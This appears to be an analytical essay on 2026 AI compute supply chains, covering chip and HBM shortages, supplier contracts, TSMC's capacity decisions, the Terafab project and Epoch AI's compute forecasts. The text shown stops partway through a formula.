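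Huawei could possibly build a site the size of Colossus 2, but it would not have enough chips. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or 62 percent of Colossus 2. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

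The satellite images show less about what is holding Horinger back. The cooling equipment on its four main AI buildings could support 286 megawatts, but only an estimated 170 were in use. One building had not opened, which accounts for 46 megawatts of the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gets the other 70 or so by assuming that the racks are 76 percent full, a reported average for the whole Horinger district, and nobody has counted the empty racks in these buildings.

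Construction was not especially quick either. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building opened in June 2025, and three were running by August 2026. Buildings there have taken about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, twice as long as Everlyn and colleagues' 12 months. Huawei may have seen little point in rushing to finish halls it could not fill, but the images cannot show its reasons.

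Everlyn and colleagues also report many vacant data centres in China. Much of that space was built for small customers and does not suit AI racks, so the vacancies do not prove a lack of chips. China can have too many data centres and too little AI capacity at the same time. Everlyn and colleagues find that developers are still filling new AI halls quickly despite the chip shortage.

HBM is the scarce part in Huawei's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that growing Chinese production will narrow the gap to 11 times in 2028. By then, each chip's performance will matter more, because Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory will have grown from almost three times to nine. Horinger should reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

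### Double ordering and the risk of a glut

A shortage gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose a supplier can make 80 units and divides them in proportion to orders. Two buyers need 50 units each. If both order 50, each gets 40.

If one buyer orders 100 instead, it gets 53 and the other gets 27. The second buyer then doubles its order too, and both are back to 40. The supplier now sees orders for 200 units and a shortfall of 120, when the real shortfall is 20. If it expands to 200, it will have twice the capacity its customers need.

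Buyers can also order the same part from two suppliers and cancel with the slower one. Each company in the supply chain sees only its own customers' orders, and if each adds a safety margin, the exaggeration of demand grows from the data centre to the toolmaker. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

Orders for machinery can fall even when nobody has exaggerated demand. Suppose a chipmaker increases its capacity from 100 to 130 units in one year and buys new machines for the extra 30 units. If growth slows to 15 percent the next year, it needs new machines for only 19.5 units. The toolmaker's sales drop by 35 percent although chip production is still rising.

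Memory makers went through such a cycle recently. After the pandemic they had far too much capacity, lost more than $20 billion and cut the number of wafers they processed by up to 40 percent, according to Tunguz. Cloud companies made the slump worse in 2023 by buying GPUs instead of ordinary servers. Shipments of ordinary servers fell 22 percent, but by 2025 memory was scarce.

Speculative and duplicate requests have swollen the queues for grid connections, the clearest case of exaggerated demand in 2026. GE Vernova's reserved turbine slots are also less binding than firm orders, and SK hynix's customers may be requesting more HBM than they need.

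Logic chips show less sign of false orders. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about investing more than $50 billion in a year. He spent three or four months talking to cloud companies, looked at their finances and asked for evidence that AI was helping their businesses. These checks and TSMC's visits to customers' building sites make it harder for customers to order the same wafers twice. The strong market for old GPUs also suggests that customers use most of what they receive.

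But real orders can also lead to a glut, because new capacity arrives years after the decision to build it. TSMC's additional N3 fabs open in 2027 and 2028, and Tunguz expects new transformer plants and turbine lines to start delivering in the same two years. Analysts expect TSMC to spend even more in 2027, with forecasts as high as $90 billion, 张 reports. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* considers the next 12 months of chip orders fairly safe, but warns that 2027 and 2028 could be very different if AI earns less than investors hope or if data centres cannot get power.

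Suppliers know the risk. In remarks that Tunguz quotes, Barry Powell of Siemens told Bloomberg that "at some point there could be a bubble" and that the company was racing to earn back its investments before then.

Some suppliers would replace AI customers more easily than others. Utilities need transformers and turbines even without AI, phone makers would probably take back N3 wafers, and memory companies can use much of their equipment for ordinary DRAM. The factories that assemble and test 200-kilowatt racks, however, have hardly any customers outside AI.

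## Who coordinates the chain: contracts, finance and ownership

Nobody is in charge of the whole chain. TSMC builds a fab if it expects cloud companies to want the chips in three years, which depends on whether they will have power by then. A utility builds a substation if it expects the data centre to be built, and the data centre's owner borrows the money if it expects to get chips. Any of them can end up with an expensive facility it has no use for because somebody else was late.

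Suppose that a wafer sells for $20,000 and takes $4,000 of materials and labour, so each sale brings in $16,000. The plant costs another $8,000 per wafer, whether or not anyone buys. If p is the probability that the customer takes the wafer, adding capacity pays when:

p × income from a sale + (1 − p) × payment if the customer cancels > cost of the plant

| Customer's commitment | Payment if the customer cancels | Lowest p at which building pays |
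|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50% |
| Prepayment of $4,000, deducted from the price | $4,000 | 33% |
| Promise to pay half the price in any case | $10,000 | Any |

The customer has much more at stake than the supplier. In the one-gigawatt Rubin example, each missing N3 wafer holds up about $1.4 million of buildings and equipment. Prepaying $4,000 on each of the 27,000 wafers would take $108 million, or 0.3 percent of the cost of the site. On these numbers, buyers should be willing to carry a lot of the supplier's risk.

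### Contracts that move the risk

Reservations commit buyers the least. More than half of GE Vernova's turbine backlog is made up of reserved slots, which developers can give up more easily than firm orders.

Long-term purchase contracts commit the buyer to more. Tesla's $16.5 billion contract with Samsung runs to the end of 2033, long enough for Samsung to equip a fab and recover some of the cost. Memory customers have asked SK hynix for contracts of more than five years, but the company still carries the risk on nearly half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

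Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays an agreed minimum even if it uses nothing. When the cloud company CoreWeave went public in March 2025, it disclosed that such contracts had brought in 96 percent of its 2024 revenue and that customers typically paid 15 to 25 percent in advance. CoreWeave could borrow against the contracts to buy GPUs.

Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's production lines and EUV machines. SK hynix hardly needs the cash, so the offers matter mostly as a commitment, since a customer that has paid for a machine loses money if it walks away. The offers do not increase the number of machines available, so if SK hynix gets more, another chipmaker gets fewer.

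Electricity contracts are the longest. Amazon's agreement with the Susquehanna nuclear plant runs to 2042. Utilities have also started to use take-or-pay terms to find out which customers are serious. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a rule for the state's largest utility, which had stopped accepting new data centres. A new data centre above 25 megawatts must now pay for at least 85 percent of the power it requested, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. Once developers had to make this commitment, the utility's list of proposed projects shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

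These contracts are hard to match because their lengths differ so much. A power plant's owner wants a buyer for 15 or 20 years, GPUs lose most of their value in about four, and an AI lab can hardly predict its revenue for next year. The company in the middle, usually a cloud provider, makes long commitments to suppliers and gets shorter ones from customers. It also has to sign with each supplier separately, so if the grid connection is a year late, it is still bound by its take-or-pay contracts for chips and memory.

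### How TSMC decides what to build

TSMC plans by adding up what its customers ask for and by making its own estimate of how much AI computing the world will want. The two figures don't match. In July, Wei said he believed every customer was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", according to TSMC's transcript.

This can happen without anyone lying or ordering twice. If three cloud companies each plan to win 40 percent of the same market, each plan may be reasonable, but together the companies would order chips for 120 percent of it. Wei said chief executives are supposed to be aggressive, so TSMC has to make its own judgment.

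TSMC's checks have become more physical over the year. In January Wei relied mostly on conversations with cloud companies and on their accounts, which convinced him that "they are very rich". By July TSMC was also tracking buildings and racks, and by October its own teams were inspecting construction and power supply in the United States. Wei told investors that the teams found the cloud companies well prepared, according to 张's transcript of the call. 박 reports that TSMC still found more demand than it could supply after allowing for customers' finances, construction and power.

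An inspector can confirm that a data hall is being built, but not that anyone will pay to use it in 2029, so TSMC's checks are better at catching late buildings than at predicting a fall in demand. Wei said in January that he did not know whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row.

TSMC also has reasons to build too little rather than too much. It loses money on an empty fab, while most of the harm from a shortage falls on its customers. The company aims for a gross margin of at least 56 percent over good and bad years, which it can't reach with half-empty fabs. New capacity is also getting more expensive. TSMC says a given amount of N2 capacity takes substantially more capital than the same amount of N3. Wei named higher tool prices as the second reason for July's budget increase, after demand, so some of the extra billions won't add capacity.

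Competition, however, gives TSMC a reason to spend more, because a long shortage could send its customers to Samsung or Intel. In April an analyst asked whether TSMC would raise spending to keep customers from leaving. Wei replied that it planned around customers' demand, not competitors, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). But by July he said that TSMC considered the competition every time, and in October he said that it had no intention of leaving business to others.

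### Who gets the chips in a shortage

*Artificial Intelligence*, the August 2026 paper on supply-chain chokepoints, measures how few suppliers each step has. It uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

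| Step | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | about 10,000 | 1 |

So a cloud company can look for other customers if it dislikes the terms its current ones offer, but an accelerator designer that dislikes TSMC's terms has almost no alternative supplier. The scores mostly rest on market data from 2025, and some have probably changed. The HBM score is based on SK hynix having about 57 percent of the market. If Samsung and SK hynix now had 40 percent each and Micron 20, the index would be 3,600, still twice the threshold. The packaging score covers TSMC's kind of packaging, so it leaves out much of the competition from Intel's EMIB.

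TSMC is the sole supplier in a shortage, but it doesn't auction its output because Wei has ruled out sudden large price increases, so it has to choose between customers in some other way. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* quotes him insisting that TSMC does not "play favorites among our customers".

TSMC's sales have nevertheless shifted heavily towards AI. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from about $18.5 billion to $31.8 billion, while smartphone revenue fell from $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion. Part of that decline is seasonal, and high memory prices have also hurt phone sales, so the figures don't prove that TSMC turned phone makers away. But they are consistent with SemiAnalysis's account that TSMC puts AI customers first.

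Wei's statement and SemiAnalysis's can both be true if TSMC favours whichever customers have a building, power and money ready, rather than particular companies. A supplier that wants its chips in use has good reason to do this. Under such a rule, a customer that secured its electricity five years ago also gets more wafers today, while a newcomer without a substation gets none, even if its idea is good.

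TSMC has a hold on chipmaking but is open to competition in packaging. In July, C.C. Wei said that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing method. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, and customers have no reason to buy more dies than they can package. The company has become less modest in other matters. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources noticed it asserting its bargaining power more openly on the October call.

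### Nvidia's suppliers and the cloud companies' own chips

Companies have found three ways to organise the chain:

| | Specialised firms led by Nvidia | A cloud or AI company with its own chip | One owner of nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Most AI sites | Google, Amazon, OpenAI with Broadcom | Terafab, if it succeeds |
| Who matches chips to sites | Nvidia and its customers, by contract | The company itself | The owner |
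| If one site is late | Another customer can take the chips | Another of its own sites may take them | Same, or the fab makes less |
| Still comes from outside | Wafers, memory, packaging, racks | Wafers, memory, packaging, racks | Machines and materials |

Nvidia coordinates its supply chain by making commitments to both suppliers and customers. At the end of October 2025 it had $50.3 billion of commitments to suppliers, almost as much as its revenue for that quarter. A memory maker will build a production line for Nvidia that it would not build on a young cloud company's promise. Because Nvidia sells the same racks to many buyers, it can redirect them if one buyer's data hall is late.

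Nvidia also supports some of its buyers. In September 2025 it agreed that until April 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell, an agreement initially worth $6.3 billion. AMD went further the following month to win OpenAI as a customer for six gigawatts of its GPUs. It gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI deploys the chips and AMD's share price rises.

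Such deals let a lab or a small cloud company order equipment that it could not otherwise finance. They are weakest when demand for AI falls, which is when the industry most needs them. Nvidia would then have to pay for CoreWeave's unused machines just as its own sales dropped, and OpenAI's right to AMD shares would be worth less. TSMC's Wei said in July that the company had made no such financial arrangements.

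Google and Amazon have less need for guarantees because they know their own plans. At each company, the same management can decide to delay a chip, enlarge a hall or accept a less efficient accelerator that is available sooner. Other companies can't take over Google's or Amazon's chips as easily as a standard Nvidia rack, but they can rent them. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. OpenAI is trying to get the same control through partners. It is designing its own chip but using other companies' factories and, mostly, their buildings.

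Even so, Google can coordinate its chips with its data centres perfectly and still have to wait for HBM.

### Terafab

Elon Musk plans to coordinate the chain by owning the factories as well. Terafab, a joint project of SpaceX and Tesla in Grimes County, Texas, is meant to make and package logic and memory chips under one roof. SpaceX already owns the Colossus 2 data centre, so the same company would control nearly every step from the wafer to the running model. Hong (2026) reports in *Everything’s bigger in Texas* that the plan is for 100 million square feet of floor space, more than five times as much as the largest building today, and for enough chips each year to use over a terawatt of power.

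Adding a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of capacity a year would take 27 to 37 million N3 wafers a year, based on the Rubin example's 27,000 to 37,000 per gigawatt. That is roughly 18 to 25 times TSMC's N3 output rate in late 2025. It would also take about 3,500 EUV machines, by Dylan Patel's estimate of three and a half for each gigawatt a year. ASML sold around 50 in 2025.

The first phase, which will cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, is much more believable. A common estimate for a new leading-edge fab is $28 billion for 50,000 wafers a month. At that rate, $16.8 billion would buy capacity for 30,000 wafers a month, enough for about 10 to 13 gigawatts of accelerators a year. That is about 1 percent of the terawatt but still a very large addition to the world's supply. This estimate assumes that all the money goes into logic and that the fab works as well as an experienced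 company's, and neither is likely.

#### The case for one roof

Economists have an old argument for joining successive monopolies, which the chokepoints paper traces to Joseph Spengler in 1950. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units at a price P, and production costs nothing. A single owner earns the most by charging 50 and selling 50 units. If one monopolist sells chips to another that sells computing, the first charges 50, the second adds its own margin and charges 75, and customers buy only 25 units. The argument helps little in 2026, even though TSMC, SK hynix and Nvidia all earn very high margins on the same rack, because the factories are full and lower prices would not produce more wafers.

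Speed is the better argument for doing the work in one building. Chip engineers learn by making a batch, finding what went wrong and trying again. Suppose each round removes 20 percent of the defects, starting from 0.5 per square centimetre. If a round takes five months because dies travel between companies, defect density falls to 0.17 after two years, and the earlier formula gives a yield of 24 percent for an 840-square-millimetre die. If working in one building cuts each round to three months, defect density falls to 0.08 over the same period and the yield reaches 49 percent.

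Musk plans to start with standard chipmaking equipment, modify it to process more wafers, and build custom tools wherever there is a bottleneck, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*. He said that he had toured TSMC's and Samsung's fabs, that they did not use custom equipment, and that Tesla was excellent at making its own. His companies have built quickly before, as at Colossus 2.

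#### Why the know-how is hard to buy

A data centre is mostly assembled from parts that already work, whereas a fab with working machines still produces bad chips, often for a year or more. Even if a rival runs short rounds of experiments, TSMC keeps an advantage because it runs many experiments at the same time on more than 100,000 N3 wafers a month and starts from a process with few defects. Wei, repeating a customer's remark, said that choosing a chip technology was not a simple purchase.

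TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January that the defect rate at the company's Arizona plant was almost equal to Taiwan's. So leading-edge chip manufacturing can move to the United States, but in this case it was moved by the company that already knew how to do it.

Terafab therefore needs a partner. Intel announced in April that it would take part, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, reaffirmed this in October. Intel can bring a modern logic process, though its 18A yields were still below its goal a year earlier. It can help less with memory, because it stopped making DRAM in 1985. Terafab's team reportedly also asked Samsung for support. Samsung knows how to make both logic and memory, but it would be teaching a customer to compete with it. People in the industry told 박 that chipmakers worry about this.

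TSMC has been talking to Terafab too. In October Wei said that various forms of ownership were possible but that TSMC had to run the plant. Musk had already written that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC could at most sublease part of it, according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). The two positions could be reconciled if TSMC rented one building on the site and ran only that. TSMC would then get a building shell in Texas without having to construct it, and Terafab would have an experienced chipmaker next door. But the chips from that building would come from an outside supplier, and Musk set out to avoid relying on one.

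#### Schedule and progress

SpaceX's TeraFab project in Grimes County, Texas, had broken ground and filed for construction permits by early December 2026 (Graves, 2026, *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*). The companies have asked two school districts to tax only about 48 percent of the property's value for ten years per phase, and said they would probably build elsewhere, for example in Arizona, without the tax break. Texas has added a $30 million grant. Local residents doubt that the county has the roads and housing for so many new people (Graves, 2026, *SpaceX TeraFab project brings growth to Navasota and Grimes County*).

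The published dates are ambitious. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives a target of 2027 for test chips and a wider timeline to 2028. Wei said in April that any new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach volume production. On that schedule, a fab started in December 2026 would reach volume between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Test chips in 2027 would probably have to come from a smaller pilot line or a partner's fab.

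Even if Terafab succeeded, the minimum rule would still apply within it. If its memory line had poor yields, its logic line would make dies without enough memory to go with them, and SpaceX would have to buy HBM from the same three companies as everyone else. A specialised foundry can sell its wafers to another customer that has memory, but Terafab is designed to serve two customers with the same chief executive.

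### Whether money is now the limit

The suppliers have plenty of money. In the third quarter, TSMC generated NT$920 billion in cash from operations and spent NT$443 billion on fabs and equipment. It finished September with about $126 billion in cash and securities. It could pay for faster expansion if it could get the machines and buildings sooner.

For the cloud companies it is a closer thing. At the start of 2026 three of the largest announced plans to spend more than their businesses had brought in the year before:

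| Company | Cash from operations, 2025 | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $140 billion | about $200 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $165 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $116 billion | $115–135 billion |

At the midpoint of each range, the companies planned to spend $505 billion, against cash flow of $421 billion. Their cash flow would have to grow by a fifth to cover that spending, with nothing left for dividends. Companies this profitable can easily borrow the difference for a year or two. But they cannot let spending outgrow their income indefinitely, and the chain's expansion plans for 2028 rely on them or someone else continuing to pay.

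AI labs and newer cloud companies depend much more on investors. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, more than four times the cost of Terafab's first phase. But it then reported a quarterly loss of $541 million, and the full expansion Alex describes would cost $119 billion.

By mid-October Asian chip shares were falling sharply as investors grew more nervous about rising interest rates, doubtful returns on AI and calls to slow its development, 박 reports. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of American chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

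A company that pays for its data centres out of profits can ignore a fall in its share price for a while, but one that funds them by selling shares must issue a third more shares to raise the same amount if the price falls by a quarter. Companies that borrow fall between the two. One extra percentage point of interest on a $37.3 billion site adds $373 million a year, about as much as the site would lose from two weeks without power. A project that earns well can absorb the extra interest, and only one that was barely worth building would fail because of it. A young company faces a greater risk of being unable to borrow at all.

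So far, money seems to affect who builds more than how much the industry builds. TSMC was still short of advanced capacity in late November, after most of the fall in share prices, so a buyer that dropped out would probably have freed wafers for another. But buyers had ordered those wafers long before the autumn, and a fab or turbine order cancelled now would reduce computing capacity only in 2028 or later. If finance becomes the limit, the first signs should appear in contracts, as developers give up turbine slots, memory customers ask for shorter terms, and lenders stop accepting an AI lab's promise to pay.

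## What the linked supply chain means for forecasts of AI compute

Forecasters of AI compute have to predict chips, memory, power and construction together, because a shortage of any one can limit the total. Epoch AI attempted this in its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* and concluded that electricity would probably limit the largest training runs before chips did. In 2026, chips and memory are scarcer than electricity, and AI data centres already use more power than the study allowed for.

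### Why forecasters start from supply

Most forecasters start from supply, rather than from how many people will use AI and for what, because customers want more compute than suppliers can deliver. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. A month later, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. As long as the shortage lasts, supply determines how much compute runs. Supply is also easier to see in advance, since a fab takes years to build and satellites can photograph a data centre.

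The simplest method is to extend a trend. If capacity grows by a factor g each year, then:

capacity after t years = capacity today × gᵗ

The power needs of the largest AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI extended that trend and found that the largest one in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A trend reflects all the ways companies have got around past obstacles, including those the forecaster doesn't know about. But it doesn't show when the growth will end, and small errors in the growth rate compound quickly. Epoch AI's simulations had the computing capacity of the largest site growing by 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Over four years, that range becomes 28-fold to almost 680-fold.

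The other method is to estimate how much computing each input could support and take the lowest figure. This can reveal a limit before anyone reaches it. But the forecaster has to guess how suppliers will respond to high prices, and can easily miss capacity that nobody has planned yet.

Both methods usually count peak arithmetic capacity, which can differ a lot from useful work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

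### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI asked how large a single training run could be in 2030. It measured size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. The study examined four limits:

| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
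| Power, across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency limits training because a model learns from batches of data one after another. Each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the chips, which limits how many batches fit into nine months.

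Epoch AI's power forecast starts with the roughly 40 gigawatts that all American data centres could draw in 2024. At 15 percent growth a year, that would become 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would need 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of those 30 gigawatts and put 80 percent of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts.

That would be enough to stay on trend. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

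To combine the limits, Epoch AI gave every uncertain input a probability distribution and correlated some of them. For example, it assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in GPU production, because a company that invests heavily in chips will probably invest in power too. It estimated that training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030. That estimate mostly reflects the limit on power, since the logarithmic midpoint of the range for power across many sites was also 2 × 10²⁹, while the median for chips was 9 × 10²⁹.

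### The assumptions two years later

The chip forecast has held up well. Epoch AI expected GPU production to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and each new chip to be 44 percent faster than a year earlier. Together, these rates imply that the computing capacity added each year would be 1.9 to 2.9 times the previous year's. The actual multiple has been about 2.5 since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6 in 2023.

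The supply of AI chips is ahead of the study's 2030 timeline. The study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require global production of about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, if one lab could get a fifth of them. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, it would pass 100 million in spring 2027, or in autumn 2027 if growth slowed to 2.5 times a year.

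The study was less accurate about what would limit chip production. It treated packaging and HBM as the constraints and assumed about 20 percent of leading-edge wafers would go to data-centre GPUs. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that AI systems will use about 900,000 N3 wafers in 2026, almost a quarter of the number of N3 and N5 wafers that foundries made in 2025. The 900,000 figure includes wafers for processors and network chips but excludes those for Blackwell. Epoch AI had considered it plausible that GPUs would come to dominate TSMC's newest nodes, but left this out of its main forecast.

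Power has grown much faster than the study assumed. The study has American AI data centres growing from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030, which implies about 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which would draw over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone. Applying the usual factors for other equipment (1.74) and for cooling and losses (1.3) raises the total to about 23 gigawatts. If the United States has half, as Epoch AI assumed in a later study of power demand, its share is more than 11 gigawatts, nearly twice the implied 6.5. By late 2026 the sites in Epoch AI's database, most of them American, had 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. The United States will probably pass 30 gigawatts well before 2030.

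The forecast was too low because the study capped power growth at what utilities and independent analysts expected. Developers then built their own gas plants and took over sites that already had a grid connection. Epoch AI had noted that power might be easier to expand than chip production because the energy industry is less concentrated. So far, events have supported that remark better than the ranking of power as a tighter constraint than chips. The ranking could still prove right for 2030, when more fabs will be open and many grid connections will still be years away.

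Nobody can yet check the headline forecast directly. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from there would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in just over four years, in late 2029. But companies now disclose little about their training runs, so there may already be larger ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is more cautious about 2030. It finds current trends consistent with continued improvement, but says progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. It gives shortages of data or energy as examples of what could slow progress, and AI that helps with AI research as an example of what could speed it up. The report forecasts AI capabilities, which depend on training methods as well as compute,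 so progress could slow even if compute kept growing. A shortage of wafers or HBM could slow progress in the same way as a shortage of energy.

### The argument for a slowdown

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in AI compute would slow because bigger projects take longer. Investors won't risk a thousandfold expansion at once, since the returns are uncertain. They will pay for a moderate increase, see what the resulting AI earns, and then decide on the next one. But each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, as companies go from renting chips to building data centres and finally fabs, so investors wait longer each time for the evidence they need.

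OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected that to take until about 2035.

The five-year delay looks too long at first. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so it should add less than two years and move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI gets a later date because the delays accumulate. A simple version of the calculation shows how. Suppose that growing 2.2-fold takes one year at first and that each further step takes about four months longer than the one before:

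| Value of compute at the start of the step | Years to grow 2.2-fold | Years since mid-2025 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $33 billion | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| $73 billion | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| $160 billion | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| $351 billion | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| $773 billion | 0.9 to reach $1 trillion | 9.3 |

The total is a little over nine years, so the date is late 2034. This depends on the company finishing each step before it commits to the next. If it places the next order while the current site is still being built, it avoids much of the delay.

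Epoch AI acknowledged several weaknesses in its argument. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, better benchmarks might show investors what a model is worth before anyone deploys it, and lead times might grow only half as fast as expected. In the calculation above, halving the extra time per step brings the date forward to late 2032. The argument also concerns a lab's total stock of compute, so a single training run could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the lab gave it a larger share.

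### What has happened since

The largest sites have kept growing fast. These six held the records for both computing capacity and power at the time:

| Date | Site | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 MW | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW | 470,000 |
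| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW | 690,000 |
| Mid-2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1.1 million |

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year). Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more computing per watt.

These records are only an indirect test, since a lab can rent many sites. The labs' spending is a more direct one. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. That is a threefold increase, while the forecast implied less than 2.2-fold for the year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

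The slowdown had not arrived by 2026, but this is weak evidence against the argument about lead times, because much of this growth came from orders already placed. Builders had started on New Carlisle, Abilene and Colossus 2 by February 2025, months before the forecast, so these sites could not have shown a reaction to longer lead times in 2026.

The evidence against the other half of the argument, that delays accumulate, is stronger. Investors could learn whether AI was earning money without waiting for a new site, because the labs could sell more from chips they already rented. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Companies also committed to the next site before the current one was finished, whereas the argument assumes that they wait.

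The years 2027 and 2028 will be a better test. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected a return to the trend when QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion opened. In its September forecast of power records, Colossus 2 would grow to 1,531 megawatts by February 2027, which would shorten the lull. But Cedar Rapids was not among the future record holders, and the three sites due to set records in 2028 had only about half the power needed to match the trend. A line fitted to the planned sites rises 1.5-fold a year, doubling every 20 months.

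Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown. One reason to discount it further is that satellite images from September 2026 can't show sites started after that date. xAI took 16 months to go from clearing land to a gigawatt at Colossus 2, and a builder that fast could start in January 2027 and set a record in May 2028. But the three largest sites all opened months behind schedule, and the 2028 sites may be late too.

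### How labs can outgrow the industry

A lab can also grow without adding to the world's supply of chips, by taking over compute that others were using. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

The leading AI developers could still gain a lot of compute by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems that select ads and videos, among other uses.

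The estimates are rough, partly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold are already running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and OpenAI's 1.7 million were 11 percent of them. If it takes two quarters, 12 million were running and OpenAI's share was 14 percent. Google DeepMind's compute is even harder to estimate because Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI puts it at 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

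If the labs' compute grows by a factor a each year and the world's by a factor b, then:

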